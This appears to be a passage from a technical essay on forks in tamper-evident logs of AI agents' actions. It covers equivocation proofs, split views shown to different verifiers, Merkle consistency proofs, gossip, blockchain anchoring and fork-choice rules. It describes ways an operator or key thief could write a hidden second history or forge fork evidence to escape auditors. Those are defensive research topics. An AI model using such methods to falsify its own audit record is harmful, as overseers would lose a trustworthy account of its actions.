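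SSV Network's *Post-Mortem* (2025) describes a similar case on 10 September 2025, in which 39 Ethereum validators were penalised. Their owner, Ankr, had mistakenly started a parallel copy during maintenance, so the same keys were active in two places. According to Polkadot's *Offenses and Slashes*, duplicate keys are the usual cause of unintentional equivocation, and the risk is close to zero if nobody duplicates a key.

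### Stolen keys and second histories

A thief who has the signing key needs only *H*(r3), the next position number and an invented event to sign a rival r4. To pass the result off as a complete log, the thief also needs a copy of the records up to r3.

Even after the recorder replaces a stolen key, the thief can use it to fork the log at any position the recorder signed with it, because verifiers must still accept the old key for those records. The thief could also add a record on the rival branch to replace the old key with one of their own. *Chain of Consciousness* defends against this by including a hash of the next key in the first record. A verifier will then notice if a thief who has only the current key introduces a different successor.

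An operator usually already has the signing key. *Threshold Choice* describes how a recorder that is offline can sign two outputs for the same step, creating a second history, and then disclose only one when it reconnects. The public registry stays consistent, and the fork becomes evidence only if the other branch is also discovered.

### Classifying forks by what a verifier can observe

A verifier who has both branches usually doesn't know what caused the fork, but can check four things.

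**Declaration.** The log may contain a record that announces the fork. In *Chain of Consciousness*, the parent agent's log receives a fork record with the fork point and the new agent's identifier. The new agent gets its own log, which starts at position 0 with a record that refers back to the parent. Strictly speaking, the result is two linked logs rather than a fork with two branches, because the new log's first record does not name the parent's record as its predecessor.

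The specification is flawed here because the parent's fork record and the new log's first record must each contain the other's hash. Neither hash can be computed first, so an implementer would have to leave one of them out of the calculation. The white paper also recommends anchoring both records immediately. Otherwise, an operator whose undeclared fork is discovered could add a declaration and claim that it was there all along.

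Forks can be classified by whether the same key signed both conflicting records. If it did, the key's holder or a thief signed two versions of the same position in the log. If two authorized keys signed one record each, neither signer has contradicted itself. *Chain of Consciousness* forbids a new agent to reuse its parent's private key, so that a declared copy can be distinguished from a single key signing conflicting records.

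**Depth.** After two processes collide, the next process usually extends whichever record it finds last, so the other remains a branch of depth 1. A deep branch means a process kept writing to it, as happens when two copies of an agent run side by side.

An anchor shows that a branch existed by a certain time. A missing anchor shows little, since the branch may be newer than the last anchor. If both branches have anchors, both existed by the times given, but the anchors do not show which branch is true.

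The table sets these observations beside the causes.

| Cause | Declaration | Signing key | Depth | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two processes append at once | none | same | often 1 | rarely on both branches |
| Restored backup | perhaps a recovery record | same | 200 for the lost branch in the example | on both, if the operator anchored often |
| Deliberate branch | yes, if the specification requires it | different, if the operator issues a new key | any | possibly on both |
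| Copied agent, both copies running | none | same | grows until someone stops a copy | possibly on both |
| Stolen key | none, or a false one | same | any | possibly on both |
| Operator's second history | none, or a false one | same | any | possibly on both |

The observations can rule out some explanations. For example, a branch of 3,000 records is unlikely to come from one collision between two processes. But the observations cannot distinguish between the last three causes, because in each, someone with the key writes valid records on both branches.

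### Classifying forks by intent

Alex and colleagues classify forks by who caused them and why:

| Type | Who starts it | Purpose | What the specification requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional | the operator | to create a new agent with the parent's experience | a fork record in the old log and a new log for the new agent |
| Backup restore | the operator, after a failure | to recover | a recovery record, and a fork record if the old log also continues |
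| Hostile | an adversary, without the operator's consent | to impersonate the agent or multiply its identities | detection by comparing the logs |
| Accidental | a system error or misconfiguration | none | the operator chooses one log and ends the other |

This is a sensible guide for an honest operator, who knows what happened and needs to know what to record, but it has no category for an operator who secretly writes a second history. The white paper addresses this danger elsewhere by relying on anchors to prevent an operator from fabricating the past.

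A verifier often cannot tell which of the four types a fork belongs to, because people with different intentions can produce the same bytes. In the backup example, the new branch begins with a recovery record that gives a power failure as the cause. An honest operator would write this record after a real power failure. An operator who restored the backup on purpose, to remove the deletion at record 4,900 from the log, could write the same record. So could a thief with a copy of the backup and the key. The recorder supplies the stated cause, and a hash or signature makes later changes to it detectable but does not show that it is true.

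Arcaeon acknowledges a similar limit in its own product. A user asked whether a restore test could distinguish an authorized continuation of an agent from an exact but unauthorized copy. Arcaeon answered that the test could not, because it can show that a copy is faithful but not that anyone had permission to run it.

To establish intent, an investigator needs evidence from outside the log, such as the cloud provider's record of the power failure, the time someone ordered the restore, or the operator's access logs. In the 2025 validator case, the conflicting signatures did not show that a maintenance error was to blame. SSV Labs, which ran the monitoring, found no sign of double signing in its own system's logs, and SSV Network reports that Ankr then confirmed the mistake.

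### What a fork proves, and against whom

Two different signed records for the same position in the same log prove that someone with the private key equivocated. Anyone with the public key can check this from the two records alone. The records do not show whether the signer was the rightful holder, a thief, or a second copy of the software that nobody meant to start.

Without signatures, two conflicting records are much weaker evidence of who forked the chain. If the chain uses secret-key tags, as in *Safety Does Not Compose*, an outsider cannot make a valid rival record, but an auditor who holds the key for checking the tags could have made one of the two. If the chain has neither tags nor signatures, anyone who has seen the genuine record can make a rival.

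Alex and colleagues claim otherwise. Their evidence of a hostile fork is a pair of records with the same number, the same previous digest and the same agent identifier, but different digests of their own. They call this "self-proving" and add that "the hash chain prevents anyone from fabricating it". However, the records in their specification have nine fields, and none of them is a signature. An outsider can fabricate the evidence in three steps:

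1. Obtain one genuine record, say number 4,801.
2. Copy its number, agent identifier and previous digest into a new record, and add an invented event.
3. Compute the new record's digest with SHA-256, which requires no secret.

The two records now meet every condition that the white paper sets. An outsider could do most of the fabrication with the code that the white paper prints for adding a record, but must first see a record. The white paper recommends keeping logs private by default, though it also lets operators disclose selected records or the full log to partners and regulators, and its sample identity document gives a web address for the whole file. The specification suspends both logs when such evidence appears, so a fabricated record could harm an innocent agent.

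The hash chain shows that both records refer to the same earlier history, and an anchor could show that the genuine record existed by a certain time. Neither the chain nor the anchor shows who wrote the other record. The white paper's claim would hold only if every record had a signature covering its position, its previous digest and the agent's identifier.

### The non-repudiable equivocation theorem

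Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026), in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, prove a stronger result for signed messages. They study agents with different operators that work on a task in turn. Each agent does part of the task and passes the rest to another. The agent A*ᵢ* that performs step *i* signs the hash of this message:

*m*ᵢ = (ID, *ts*ᵢ, *i*, *D*, A*ᵢ*, A*ᵢ*₊₁, *Q*c, *Q*r, *P*, *H*(*m*ᵢ₋₁))

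ID identifies the task, *ts*ᵢ is the time and *D* the deadline. A*ᵢ*₊₁ is the next agent, *Q*c the completed work, *Q*r the remaining work, and *P* the set of agents allowed to take part. The final field links each message to the previous one, so the messages form a hash chain with several writers.

The theorem concerns an auditor who holds two different messages with the same task, step and sender, both with valid signatures. It states that the sender is malicious, except with negligible probability. The proof runs as follows:

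1. An honest agent keeps a local list of the task and step numbers it has accepted, and rejects any repeat. It therefore signs at most one message for each step.
2. If the sender were honest, it would never have signed one of the two messages.
3. Someone else would then have had to forge the signature, or find a second message with the same hash as the one the agent signed.
4. Both are infeasible, so the sender is not honest.

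The two messages need not have the same predecessor. In the database example, r5a and r5b would therefore be as good evidence of equivocation as r4a and r4b, provided that each signature covers the log's identifier and the record's position. The position numbers add little when a verifier checks a single chain, but they let a verifier prove a conflict from two isolated records, without the records in between.

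The proof depends on secure signatures, a collision-resistant hash function, and public keys that belong to the right agents. Laws and colleagues also assume that users are honest, that malicious agents do not collude, that messages between honest agents arrive, and that the auditor is trustworthy. Most of these further assumptions are for other parts of their system, such as working out who dropped a task.

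In this theorem, "malicious" agents include those that were honest until an attacker took them over, for example through instructions hidden in their input. The attacker in the model cannot forge another agent's messages, so the model does not cover the theft of an honest agent's key. If that happened, the auditor would blame the agent whose key was stolen.

An agent restored from a backup may lose the latest entries in its list of accepted steps. If the same task then arrives again, the agent could sign a second message for a step it has already completed. It would count as malicious under the theorem, because an honest agent in the model always follows the protocol, which includes keeping the list intact. The two messages prove that the agent, or someone with its key, broke the rule against signing twice, but they do not prove an intention to deceive.

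Laws and colleagues tested their auditor against thirteen kinds of attack, and it identified the responsible agent in 98% of cases on average. None of the attacks was equivocation, so only its proof supports the theorem.

The theorem also applies only once the auditor has both messages. If both branches reach the user, the user has two results for one task and can forward them to the auditor. If a malicious agent drops one branch, the auditor can ask every permitted agent for the messages it has seen. Honest agents will supply them, which exposes any branch that reached an honest agent. But an operator that keeps its agent's log to itself can write a second branch that no other agent receives.

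## Finding a fork when each verifier sees only one branch

If the operator of the database agent sends branch A to a regulator and branch B to an insurer, both copies pass every check. This is called a split view: different verifiers receive different branches. The only sign of the fork is the difference between their copies.

The verifiers can find the fork by comparing what they have received with what others have received, or with something the operator has published where everyone sees the same thing.

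### Fork consistency

*Building secure file systems out of Byzantine storage*, by Mazières and Shasha (2002), studies a similar problem for people who share files on a server they do not trust. Its protocol prevents the server from rejoining two histories once it has split them, a property called fork consistency. *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)*, by Li, Krohn and colleagues (2004), describes a working file system based on fork consistency.

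They explain the idea with a simplified version, in which the server keeps one ordered list of everything the users have read or changed. To read or change a file, a user's software does the following:

1. It downloads the whole list and checks each user's most recent signature.
2. It checks that the user's own last operation is still in the list.
3. It appends the new operation and signs it together with everything before it.

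The server can hide an operation, though it cannot forge one. Say Ann changes a file, and the server leaves her change out of the list it sends to Ben. Ben reads the old version and signs a list without the change. If the server then shows him any later operation by Ann, her signature on it will cover the hidden change, which his list lacks. If it sends him Ann's list instead, his own last operation will be missing. To avoid detection, the server must hide all of Ann's later work from Ben and all of Ben's from Ann for as long as they both use the system.

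Cachin, shelat and Shraer's *Efficient Fork-Linearizable Access to Untrusted Shared Memory* formally defines fork-linearizability. Its central condition is that two users who both see an operation must have seen the same operations before it, in the same order. Therefore, once two users' histories diverge, they cannot rejoin.

In the real SUNDR, users sign a digest of their files and a count of each user's operations, so the system does not send the whole list each time. If the server is honest, no count ever goes down. After a fork, Ann might sign the counts (Ann 3, Ben 1) while Ben signs (Ann 2, Ben 2). Neither set could have come after the other without a count going down, so anyone who has both knows that the server has split the users.

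Under fork consistency, users who never communicate cannot detect a split. If Ann changes a file and goes offline before Ben connects, Ben cannot tell whether the server discarded her change or she never made one. Li and colleagues describe fork consistency as the strongest integrity guarantee possible without a trusted party online. They suggest adding a small trusted computer that updates one file every five seconds. Users who all see its latest update know that any split between them is at most five seconds old.

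Unlike in SUNDR, the verifiers of an agent log usually only read it. A regulator who keeps the last head and requires every new copy to extend it gets part of SUNDR's protection, since the operator can no longer move the regulator from branch A to branch B. But the operator can keep adding plausible records to both branches, and neither will contain any trace of the other.

Verifiers could close this gap by writing to the log themselves. For example, the regulator might sign a statement of the latest head every month, which the recorder would have to append as a record. The insurer would look for the regulator's statement in its own copy of the log. On branch B it would find no statement, or one about a head that does not belong to the branch. This works only if the insurer knows when to expect a statement.

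### Merkle trees and consistency proofs

To check that a hash chain has grown from 4,000 to 10,000 records with the first 4,000 unchanged, a verifier needs the 6,000 new records. A Merkle tree lets the verifier check this with a few hashes.

*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) uses such trees in public logs of website certificates, which let a browser confirm it has reached the right site. If an authority issues a certificate for a bank's website to an impostor, the bank can find it in a log and object. The log's operator periodically signs the root of a tree built from all the certificates logged so far. The root commits to the whole log, so it serves as the head.

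Branch B has seven records, the same number as the example tree in the specification. Write *T*(0–3) for the hash that covers records 0 to 3. The recorder builds the tree from the bottom:

1. It hashes each record to get *T*(0) to *T*(6).
2. It hashes neighbours in pairs, so that *T*(0–1) = *H*(*T*(0), *T*(1)), and likewise for *T*(2–3) and *T*(4–5). Record 6 has no partner yet.
3. It pairs the results, giving *T*(0–3) = *H*(*T*(0–1), *T*(2–3)) and *T*(4–6) = *H*(*T*(4–5), *T*(6)).
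4. It computes the root, *T*(0–6) = *H*(*T*(0–3), *T*(4–6)).

(The full formula puts a different byte in front of records and pairs, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a record.)

Suppose the insurer kept the head from when the log had three records, *T*(0–2) = *H*(*T*(0–1), *T*(2)), and now receives *T*(0–6). The operator supplies a consistency proof made up of four hashes: *T*(2), *T*(3), *T*(0–1) and *T*(4–6). The insurer checks them as follows:

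1. Hash *T*(0–1) with *T*(2). The result must equal the old head.
2. Hash *T*(2) with *T*(3) to get *T*(2–3), then hash *T*(0–1) with that to get *T*(0–3).
3. Hash *T*(0–3) with *T*(4–6). The result must equal the new head.

Both calculations use the same *T*(0–1) and *T*(2). If both results match, the first three records are identical in the old and new logs, unless someone has found a hash collision. A proof for a log of *n* records contains at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 1 hashes. For 10,000 records, that is 15 hashes, or 480 bytes.

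Suppose the regulator, who has the six-record head of branch A, obtains the seven-record head of branch B and asks for a proof that B's head extends A's. The proof must include a single hash for records 4 and 5 that works in calculating both heads. The hash of r4a and r5a reproduces only A's head, and the hash of r4b and r5b reproduces only B's, so the operator cannot produce a valid proof.

The operator can refuse to answer or blame a technical fault, and a missing proof does not by itself establish a fork. But the insurer has all seven records of branch B and can compute the root of the first six. If that root differs from the six-record head the operator signed for the regulator, the two verifiers have evidence of a fork without the operator's help.

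A consistency proof covers only the two heads it connects, so it cannot show whether a third exists. Both branches extend the four-record head *T*(0–3) without changing its records, so the operator can give the regulator a valid proof from that head to branch A and the insurer a valid proof from it to branch B. The operator can do this again each time the branches grow.

The 2013 Certificate Transparency specification says that comparing roots and consistency proofs can efficiently detect a log that shows different things to different people, so nobody has to trust logs blindly. Its successor, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, is more cautious. It warns that a misbehaving log can get around the auditing by showing inconsistent views, and that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party. It leaves mechanisms for comparing views outside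 the specification. The two statements are compatible because the tree only makes the comparison efficient, and somebody still has to carry it out.

Agent logs built on the same tree have the same gap. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, software that logs the actions of agents on a person's own computer. Zhang acknowledges that fully defending against split views requires comparing roots outside the system. PunkGo can export its roots but does not yet compare them. The design also does not prevent a user with full control of the computer from rebuilding the whole tree.

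### Gossip between verifiers

In gossip, verifiers exchange the latest heads they have received, along with the operator's signature and the length of the log at each head. Two heads for the same length should be identical. If the lengths differ, the verifiers need a consistency proof or the records themselves to check that the longer log extends the shorter one. Two conflicting signed heads are evidence of equivocation that either verifier can show to others.

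Comparing two heads reveals the fork only if both come from after the fork point. If the regulator's latest head is from r3, it is consistent with both branch A and branch B.

The chance of finding a fork depends on how the operator has divided the verifiers. Let *a* be the share who see branch A, in a large group. If two verifiers meet at random, the first sees A and the second B with probability *a*(1 − *a*), and the reverse is equally likely. The pair therefore crosses the split with probability

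2*a*(1 − *a*)

and *n* independent comparisons all miss it with probability

(1 − 2*a*(1 − *a*))ⁿ.

If 90% of verifiers see branch A and the rest see branch B, two verifiers chosen at random will have seen different branches 18% of the time. After 20 random pairs have compared logs, the chance that the fork is still undetected is 0.82²⁰, or about 2%.

If the operator deceives only one verifier in 1,000, two verifiers picked at random will have seen different branches about 0.2% of the time, and 20 random comparisons have about a 96% chance of missing the fork. Reducing that chance to 2% would take nearly 2,000 comparisons. An operator with something to hide from one insurer therefore has good reason to show everyone else the same branch.

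These figures count comparisons across the whole group, but the fork is easier to find if the deceived verifier takes part. When only one verifier in 1,000 has branch B, anyone it contacts will have branch A, so its first comparison exposes the fork. Requiring every verifier to compare heads with at least one other would be enough in this case. The verifiers could also avoid relying on chance by all comparing their heads with one chosen verifier. Among 1,000 verifiers, those 999 comparisons are certain to expose any split, provided that the verifiers report honestly and have heads from after the fork.

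Many agent logs will have few verifiers, which makes planned comparisons easy. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a log for fleets of machines commanded by AI systems, in which the recorder signs a Merkle root at the end of each period. The machine vendor, the algorithm provider, the factory operator, the insurer and the regulator are all meant to hold the same root, and four pairwise comparisons are enough to check that they do.

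Verifiers must be able to reach each other without going through the operator. A customer who does not know who else receives the log has nobody to compare it with, and an operator can target such customers. In SUNDR, users can leave their current network addresses in shared files so that they can find each other and exchange information about their latest operations. Li and colleagues add that cautious users can stop accessing files if they lose contact with each other, but then an ordinary network failure also interrupts their work.

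### Timestamps and single-slot registers

With anchoring, each verifier compares the head it sees with a public copy instead of with the heads other verifiers see. Whether this can expose a fork depends on the kind of public copy.

Under RFC 3161, an internet specification for trusted timestamps, a timestamping authority signs a hash together with the time. OpenTimestamps links a hash to a blockchain instead. As *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* explains, such an anchor shows that the hash existed no later than the anchor time.

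A timestamp does not establish that the log has only one branch. An operator could obtain timestamps for *H*(r5a) and *H*(r6b) on the same morning, then send the first to the regulator with branch A and the second to the insurer with branch B. Both timestamps would be genuine. The timestamping authority receives two 32-byte strings and has no reason to connect them with the same log. Even if both hashes appear on a public blockchain, the regulator would not recognise the insurer's hash as belonging to the same log.

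Timestamps still make some forks harder. If an operator decides in June to replace the log's March history, it cannot obtain a March timestamp for the new branch, so a verifier who requires prompt timestamps would reject that branch. This check would not catch an operator who prepared both branches in March and had them timestamped then.

To establish uniqueness, verifiers need a register with one slot for each signer and period, where they can all look up what a given recorder registered for, say, period 42. If the slot contains branch A's root, the insurer will find that branch B does not match, even if it does not know the regulator exists.

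The Flight Recorder's anchors work in this way. At the end of each batch, the recorder sends the batch's root to a contract, a small program on a blockchain, which files it under the recorder's identity and the batch number. Each published root is computed as

*R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ, *R*ₜ₋₁)

where *M*ₜ is the Merkle root of batch *t*. Including the previous root links the anchors in a chain of their own, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap. If a recorder submits two roots for the same batch number, Bindschaedler and colleagues treat the earlier one on the blockchain as canonical and the later one as evidence of misbehaviour.

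The verifiers must also agree on which contract and which recorder identity to look up. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that the operator publish both in a signed document. An operator could give the regulator one identity and the insurer another, and register a different branch under each. This would be another split view, but an easier one to detect, because the verifiers have to compare a short document that rarely changes instead of a new head every few minutes.

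### The Flight Recorder's fork test

To test fork detection on their synthetic log, Bindschaedler and colleagues recorded the original branch and anchored its roots. They then used a separate recorder to write a forked branch and compared the forked batches with the original's anchors. They forked the log at the same ten positions as in their other tampering tests.

| Configuration | Forks detected |
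|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 0 of 10 |
| Structured records in deterministic CBOR | 0 of 10 |
| The same with a hash chain | 0 of 10 |
| The same with a hash chain and Merkle trees | 0 of 10 |
| The same with anchoring | 10 of 10 |

Every forked batch had a different root from the anchored one, as expected, because different records give different hashes and the verifier had the original's anchors to compare. The test therefore confirms that the software works as designed, but it shows little about how an operator might try to evade it. For example, the forked branch had no anchors under a second identity, and every batch it was checked against had already been anchored.

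The test also compares anchoring with only one alternative, having no outside evidence. Two verifiers could have found the same ten forks without a blockchain by exchanging heads. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test any other kind of anchor and leave that comparison to future work.

They argue for a public blockchain because parties to a dispute may not have agreed beforehand on an institution they both trust. They say that for two companies that already share an auditor, a transparency log like those used for certificates, or a timestamping authority, may be cheaper and simpler. The timestamping authority would be a weaker substitute for detecting forks, unless it also kept one slot for each recorder in each period.

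### The cost of anchoring and the interval it leaves open

To estimate costs, Bindschaedler and colleagues put their contract on a test network and submitted 100 anchors. Each anchor used about 91,800 units of gas, the measure by which Ethereum and similar blockchains charge for computation. Using assumed prices for gas and Ethereum's currency, they converted this to dollars for Ethereum and for a layer-2 network, which processes transactions more cheaply and settles them on Ethereum. The table gives the cost of anchoring 100,000 events, and the longest a record waits for its anchor if the agent produces one event per second.

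| Events per anchor | Longest wait | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a layer-2 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 50 | 50 seconds | $13,770 | $4.59 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 500 | 500 seconds | $1,377 | $0.46 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

Gas prices fluctuate, so the dollar amounts are illustrative, but costs on the two networks differ by a factor of 3,000. On the cheaper one, an operator would have little financial reason to anchor less often than once a minute.

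During this wait, the operator can write both r4a and r4b and then anchor only the branch it prefers. No evidence of the fork remains unless a verifier has already received a head from the other branch. If the insurer has one, it will find that the head does not fit the anchored history. Verifiers therefore benefit from asking for heads before they are anchored, as long as they treat those heads as provisional.

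Agents produce events at an uneven rate, so a batch that closes only after a fixed number of events may stay open for a long time. An agent that takes 60 actions in the evening and then waits overnight for human approval would leave all 60 without an anchor until morning. The recorder could avoid this by also closing a batch every minute, whether or not it is full. At the prices assumed above, that would cost about $3.30 a day on the layer-2 network and $9,900 a day on Ethereum.

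If the blockchain is unavailable, the agent keeps working and its records stay unanchored until the connection returns. A dishonest operator could deliberately delay anchoring and blame an outage. Because the blockchain is public, a verifier can check whether other users' transactions went through at the time, but even if they did, the operator's own connection may have failed.

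## Rules for choosing one branch

Once the regulator and the insurer have compared their copies of the database agent's log, they know that it forked, but they still don't have a single history. They can't rely on the operator to tell them which branch is right, because the operator may have written both. They need a procedure that each can carry out alone and that gives both the same answer.

Most rules for choosing one branch come from blockchains, whose participants have to settle forks without a central authority. Others come from identity systems, which keep a log of the keys that control each account.

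### What agreement requires

A fork-choice rule is a function *F* that takes a set *S* of valid branches and returns one of them, *F*(*S*), as the canonical branch. Two verifiers get the same result if they meet four conditions:

- They apply the same validity checks.
- They apply the rule to the same set of branches.
- The rule ranks branches in a total order. Of any two different branches, one ranks above the other, and the rankings never run in a circle.
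- The ranking does not depend on the order in which the branches arrived, or on anything else that differs between verifiers.

Two verifiers who start with the same copies and apply the same checks end up with the same set *S* of branches. Because *S* is finite and its ranking has no ties or cycles, exactly one branch ranks above all the others. The ranking uses nothing that differs between the verifiers, so both rank the same branch first.

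The verifiers can apply the same rule correctly and still disagree if one of them lacks a branch. Suppose the rule is to select the longer branch. The insurer has both A, with six records, and B, with seven, so it selects B. The regulator has only A, so it selects A. Changing the rule would not prevent such disagreements, because a verifier who has only one branch must select it, even if the rule would select the other branch from the full set.

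Small differences in validity checks can also give verifiers different sets of valid branches. The social network Bluesky uses an identity system called did:plc, which keeps a hash-chained log of signed changes for each account. It uses a type of signature that anyone can turn into another valid one by a simple calculation, without the private key. Each record's hash covers its signature, so an outsider could alter the signature on a log's last record to make a second valid record with the same content but a different hash. PLC Directory's *did:plc Method Specification* (2025) therefore requires verifiers to accept only one of the two forms. If the insurer's software skipped this check, it would accept a branch that the regulator rejects.

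Verifiers who have different sets can pool them. If a rule uses anchors or witness signatures, they must pool those too. A total order saves them some work, because

*F*(*S*₁ ∪ *S*₂) = *F*({*F*(*S*₁), *F*(*S*₂)}).

When two verifiers combine their sets of branches, the highest-ranked branch must also rank highest in whichever set it came from. They can therefore agree on a canonical branch by exchanging only the branch each has selected and the evidence for its rank.

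Pooling is harder if a participant is dishonest and sends different branches to different verifiers at the last moment. *Orcaella* (2026), a protocol for computers that keep copies of the same history, handles this with a recovery procedure. When the honest computers discover a fork, they stop normal work. Every computer then broadcasts all its certificates for either branch, using a method that delivers the same messages to every honest recipient even if the sender is dishonest. The honest computers combine what they have received and apply one deterministic rule to it. The procedure works only if messages arrive within a known time. It also leaves the computers that caused the fork in place, so they can cause another.

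Auditors of an agent log could set a deadline for submitting branches in the same way. If a branch arrived after the deadline, they would have to either reopen the choice or refuse to consider the late branch.

### The selection procedure

The verifiers agree beforehand on an ordered list of criteria, such as length followed by anchor time. Each of them then proceeds as follows:

1. Pool all copies of the log with the other verifiers, including any anchors and witness signatures.
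2. Validate each copy from r0 onward and discard any that fails.
3. Discard duplicates and any copy that is only the beginning of another.
4. Take one of the remaining branches as the provisional choice.
5. Take another branch and find the point where it forks from the provisional choice.
6. Compare the two branches by the first criterion on the list. If they tie, move to the next criterion, and so on.
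7. If they tie on every criterion, compare the first differing records byte by byte. At the first byte that differs, the branch with the smaller value wins. If one record ends before any byte differs, the branch with the shorter record wins.
8. Keep the winner as the provisional choice, and repeat from step 5 until no branches are left.

Step 7 cannot end in a tie, because the two records would not form a fork if their bytes were identical. Comparing their hashes would almost always be enough, but two different records could in principle have the same hash.

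The verifiers can compare the branches in any order, since the highest-ranked branch wins every comparison. But the order of the criteria can change the result. In the database example, a list that starts with length selects B, and a list that starts with anchor time selects A. If the verifiers settle the list only after they have seen the branches, whoever sets the order can choose which branch is selected.

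### Greatest length

The best-known rule is to choose the longest branch, because Bitcoin uses a version of it. Adding a block to Bitcoin's chain takes a lot of computation, so a long chain is evidence that many computers have worked on it. An attacker who wants to replace the chain has to add blocks faster than all those computers combined.

The length of a branch in an agent's log shows only how much its recorder wrote, because records take little time to write. The Flight Recorder took about 48 microseconds per record. Choosing the longest branch still has practical advantages, because anyone can count records and the longest branch usually preserves the most information.

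One drawback of choosing the longest branch is that the choice can change as the branches grow. In the earlier backup example, the lost branch ended at record 5,000 and the restored log continued from record 4,800. If someone recovers the lost branch, verifiers who use this rule will select it until the restored log reaches record 5,001, then switch. Two verifiers who apply the rule a week apart could therefore select different branches without either making a mistake.

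In *LightChain*, Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi, Küpçü and Özkasap (2020) criticise the longest-chain rule as unstable because another chain can replace the main one, whose blocks then no longer count. Bitcoin users therefore wait for around six further blocks before they treat a payment as settled.

### Smallest hash

LightChain is a blockchain for devices with little storage. Each new block needs signatures from several randomly chosen participants, and occasionally two blocks get their signatures at the same time. All participants then follow the block with the lowest hash. The creator of the losing block withdraws it, removes any transactions already in the winning block, adds new ones, and resubmits the block for approval.

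A block in LightChain is final once one more block follows it. This works because the participants who approve blocks reject any block that does not extend the current end of the chain.

To apply the rule to an agent's log, verifiers read each hash as a number, so a hash beginning 3f is smaller than one beginning 9c. They need only the records, and a tie would require a hash collision. They should compare the hashes of the first records that differ between the branches, because those records never change. Comparing the heads is less reliable because every new record on a branch changes its head and could reverse the result.

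If nobody has chosen a record's contents to influence its hash, the rule works like a coin toss that everyone can check. It favours neither the longer branch nor the earlier one.

### Layered tie-breaks

Chen and Micali (2016), in *ALGORAND*, describe a payment system in which randomly chosen users vote on each block. They put the probability of a fork at 10⁻¹² or 10⁻¹⁸ and regard a procedure for resolving one as practically unnecessary, but they offer one anyway:

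1. Follow the longest chain.
2. If several chains are equally long, follow the one whose last block is not empty. If all the last blocks are empty, look at the blocks before them.
3. If there is still a tie, follow the chain whose last block has the leader with the smallest credential. The leader is the user who proposed the block, and the credential is a signature that proves the user's right to propose it.
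4. If the credentials tie, follow the chain whose last block has the smallest hash.
5. If the hashes tie, follow the chain whose last block comes first in lexicographic order, which works like alphabetical order.

When users of this system cannot agree on a proposed block, they approve an empty one instead. While the network is split, dishonest voters can withhold some votes and release them later, so that both blocks appear to have enough votes. The system prefers non-empty blocks so that honest users all follow the proposed block. If they do, the branch that starts from the empty block does not get enough votes to grow.

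An agent's log with one recorder has no elected leaders or empty blocks, so these criteria are of little use there. Their order is still useful, because Chen and Micali put the criteria that have some meaning first and end with an arbitrary comparison that always produces a result.

### Seniority of the author

Some systems rank the writers of records in advance. *Don't Mine, Wait in Line* (Ahmed and Kostiainen, 2018) proposes Robust Round Robin, a blockchain in which participants take turns creating blocks. A participant's age is the number of rounds since it joined or last created a block, and the oldest is next in line. In each round, the few oldest participants are all candidates, in case some are offline. Other participants, chosen at random as endorsers, each confirm the oldest candidate they hear from, and a candidate with enough confirmations may create the block.

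Two candidates can both get enough confirmations if some messages don't arrive and some endorsers cheat. Ahmed and Kostiainen calculate that this would happen about once in 1,200 rounds in an example with 100 endorsers, of whom 54 must confirm a candidate. They assume that an adversary controls a third of the participants and that 5% of endorsers miss the oldest candidate's message.

A participant checks that each branch is valid and selects the longest, which is the one with the fewest rounds without a block. If the branches are equally long, the participant selects the one whose block at the fork point has the older author. If the authors are the same age, the participant ranks them by the order in which they enrolled. If the same author created both blocks, the participant compares the blocks' bytes.

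Seniority is a natural tie-break here because the queue had already determined whose turn it was. Ahmed and Kostiainen explain that it cannot be the first rule applied, because the oldest candidate could then skip its turn, wait a long time, and publish a block for the round it had missed. That late block would displace everything the other participants had built since.

In an agent's log, the same key usually signs both branches, so the branches tie on key seniority and verifiers have to compare bytes to choose between them. Seniority is more useful when a log has several writers, or when a copied agent has its own key and the log records when each key came into use.

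### A rule that can leave a tie

França, Wissfeld and colleagues (2019), in *Albatross*, describe a blockchain with two kinds of block. Participants vote on macro blocks, which cannot fork. Between macro blocks, individual participants create micro blocks in turn, and these can fork. To choose between two chains, a participant compares three things, in order of priority:

1. Which chain has more macro blocks?
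2. Which chain has the blocks with the highest view number? This number goes up each time the participants replace a block producer that has taken too long.
3. Which chain has more blocks?

Two chains can tie on all three if a dishonest producer signs two micro blocks for the same turn. França and colleagues then treat the chains as equal and let the next producer build on either one. That producer's block makes one chain longer, which breaks the tie.

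Waiting for the next record to break a tie would work badly for an agent's log. If the agent stops after a disputed action, no further record will arrive. If it keeps running, the next record comes from the same recorder that signed both branches, so the recorder under suspicion chooses the branch. Comparing bytes as the final tie-break avoids both problems.

### First seen

Under a first-seen rule, a verifier keeps the first valid record it receives for each position and never replaces it. *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)* (2019) describes an identity system that uses this rule for its logs of key changes. WebOfTrust's KERI glossary entry *first seen* summarizes the rule as "First seen, always seen, never unseen." In KERI, independent witnesses check each event, and each keeps an append-only log of the consistent events it saw first.

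The rule protects a verifier from later rewriting of the records. If a thief steals an old key and signs a rival version of last year's records, a verifier who already has the genuine records will ignore the rival version. The verifier does not need to wait for anyone else or consult an outside register.

The weakness of a first-seen rule is that the chosen branch depends on which one a verifier receives first. If the operator sends branch A to the regulator and branch B to the insurer, each will keep the branch it received. Under the other rules described so far, they could agree by exchanging branches. Under a first-seen rule, they would learn from the exchange that the log forked, but each would still keep its original choice.

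A first-seen rule therefore depends on the order in which branches arrive as well as on the set of branches. KERI adds components called watchers, which compare what different verifiers saw first. If the verifiers agree, the watchers pass on only the agreed events. For cases where a key holder has signed inconsistent events, WebOfTrust describes a possible recovery process in which other parties act as judges and a jury.

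### Earliest anchor

Verifiers can agree on a branch and keep much of the protection of a first-seen rule if they compare when an outside register first recorded each branch. Alex and colleagues take this approach in *Chain of Consciousness*. They say they adapted their "first-seen-wins" rule from KERI, but they use external anchors to determine which branch came first. They presume that the branch with earlier anchors at and after the point of divergence is canonical.

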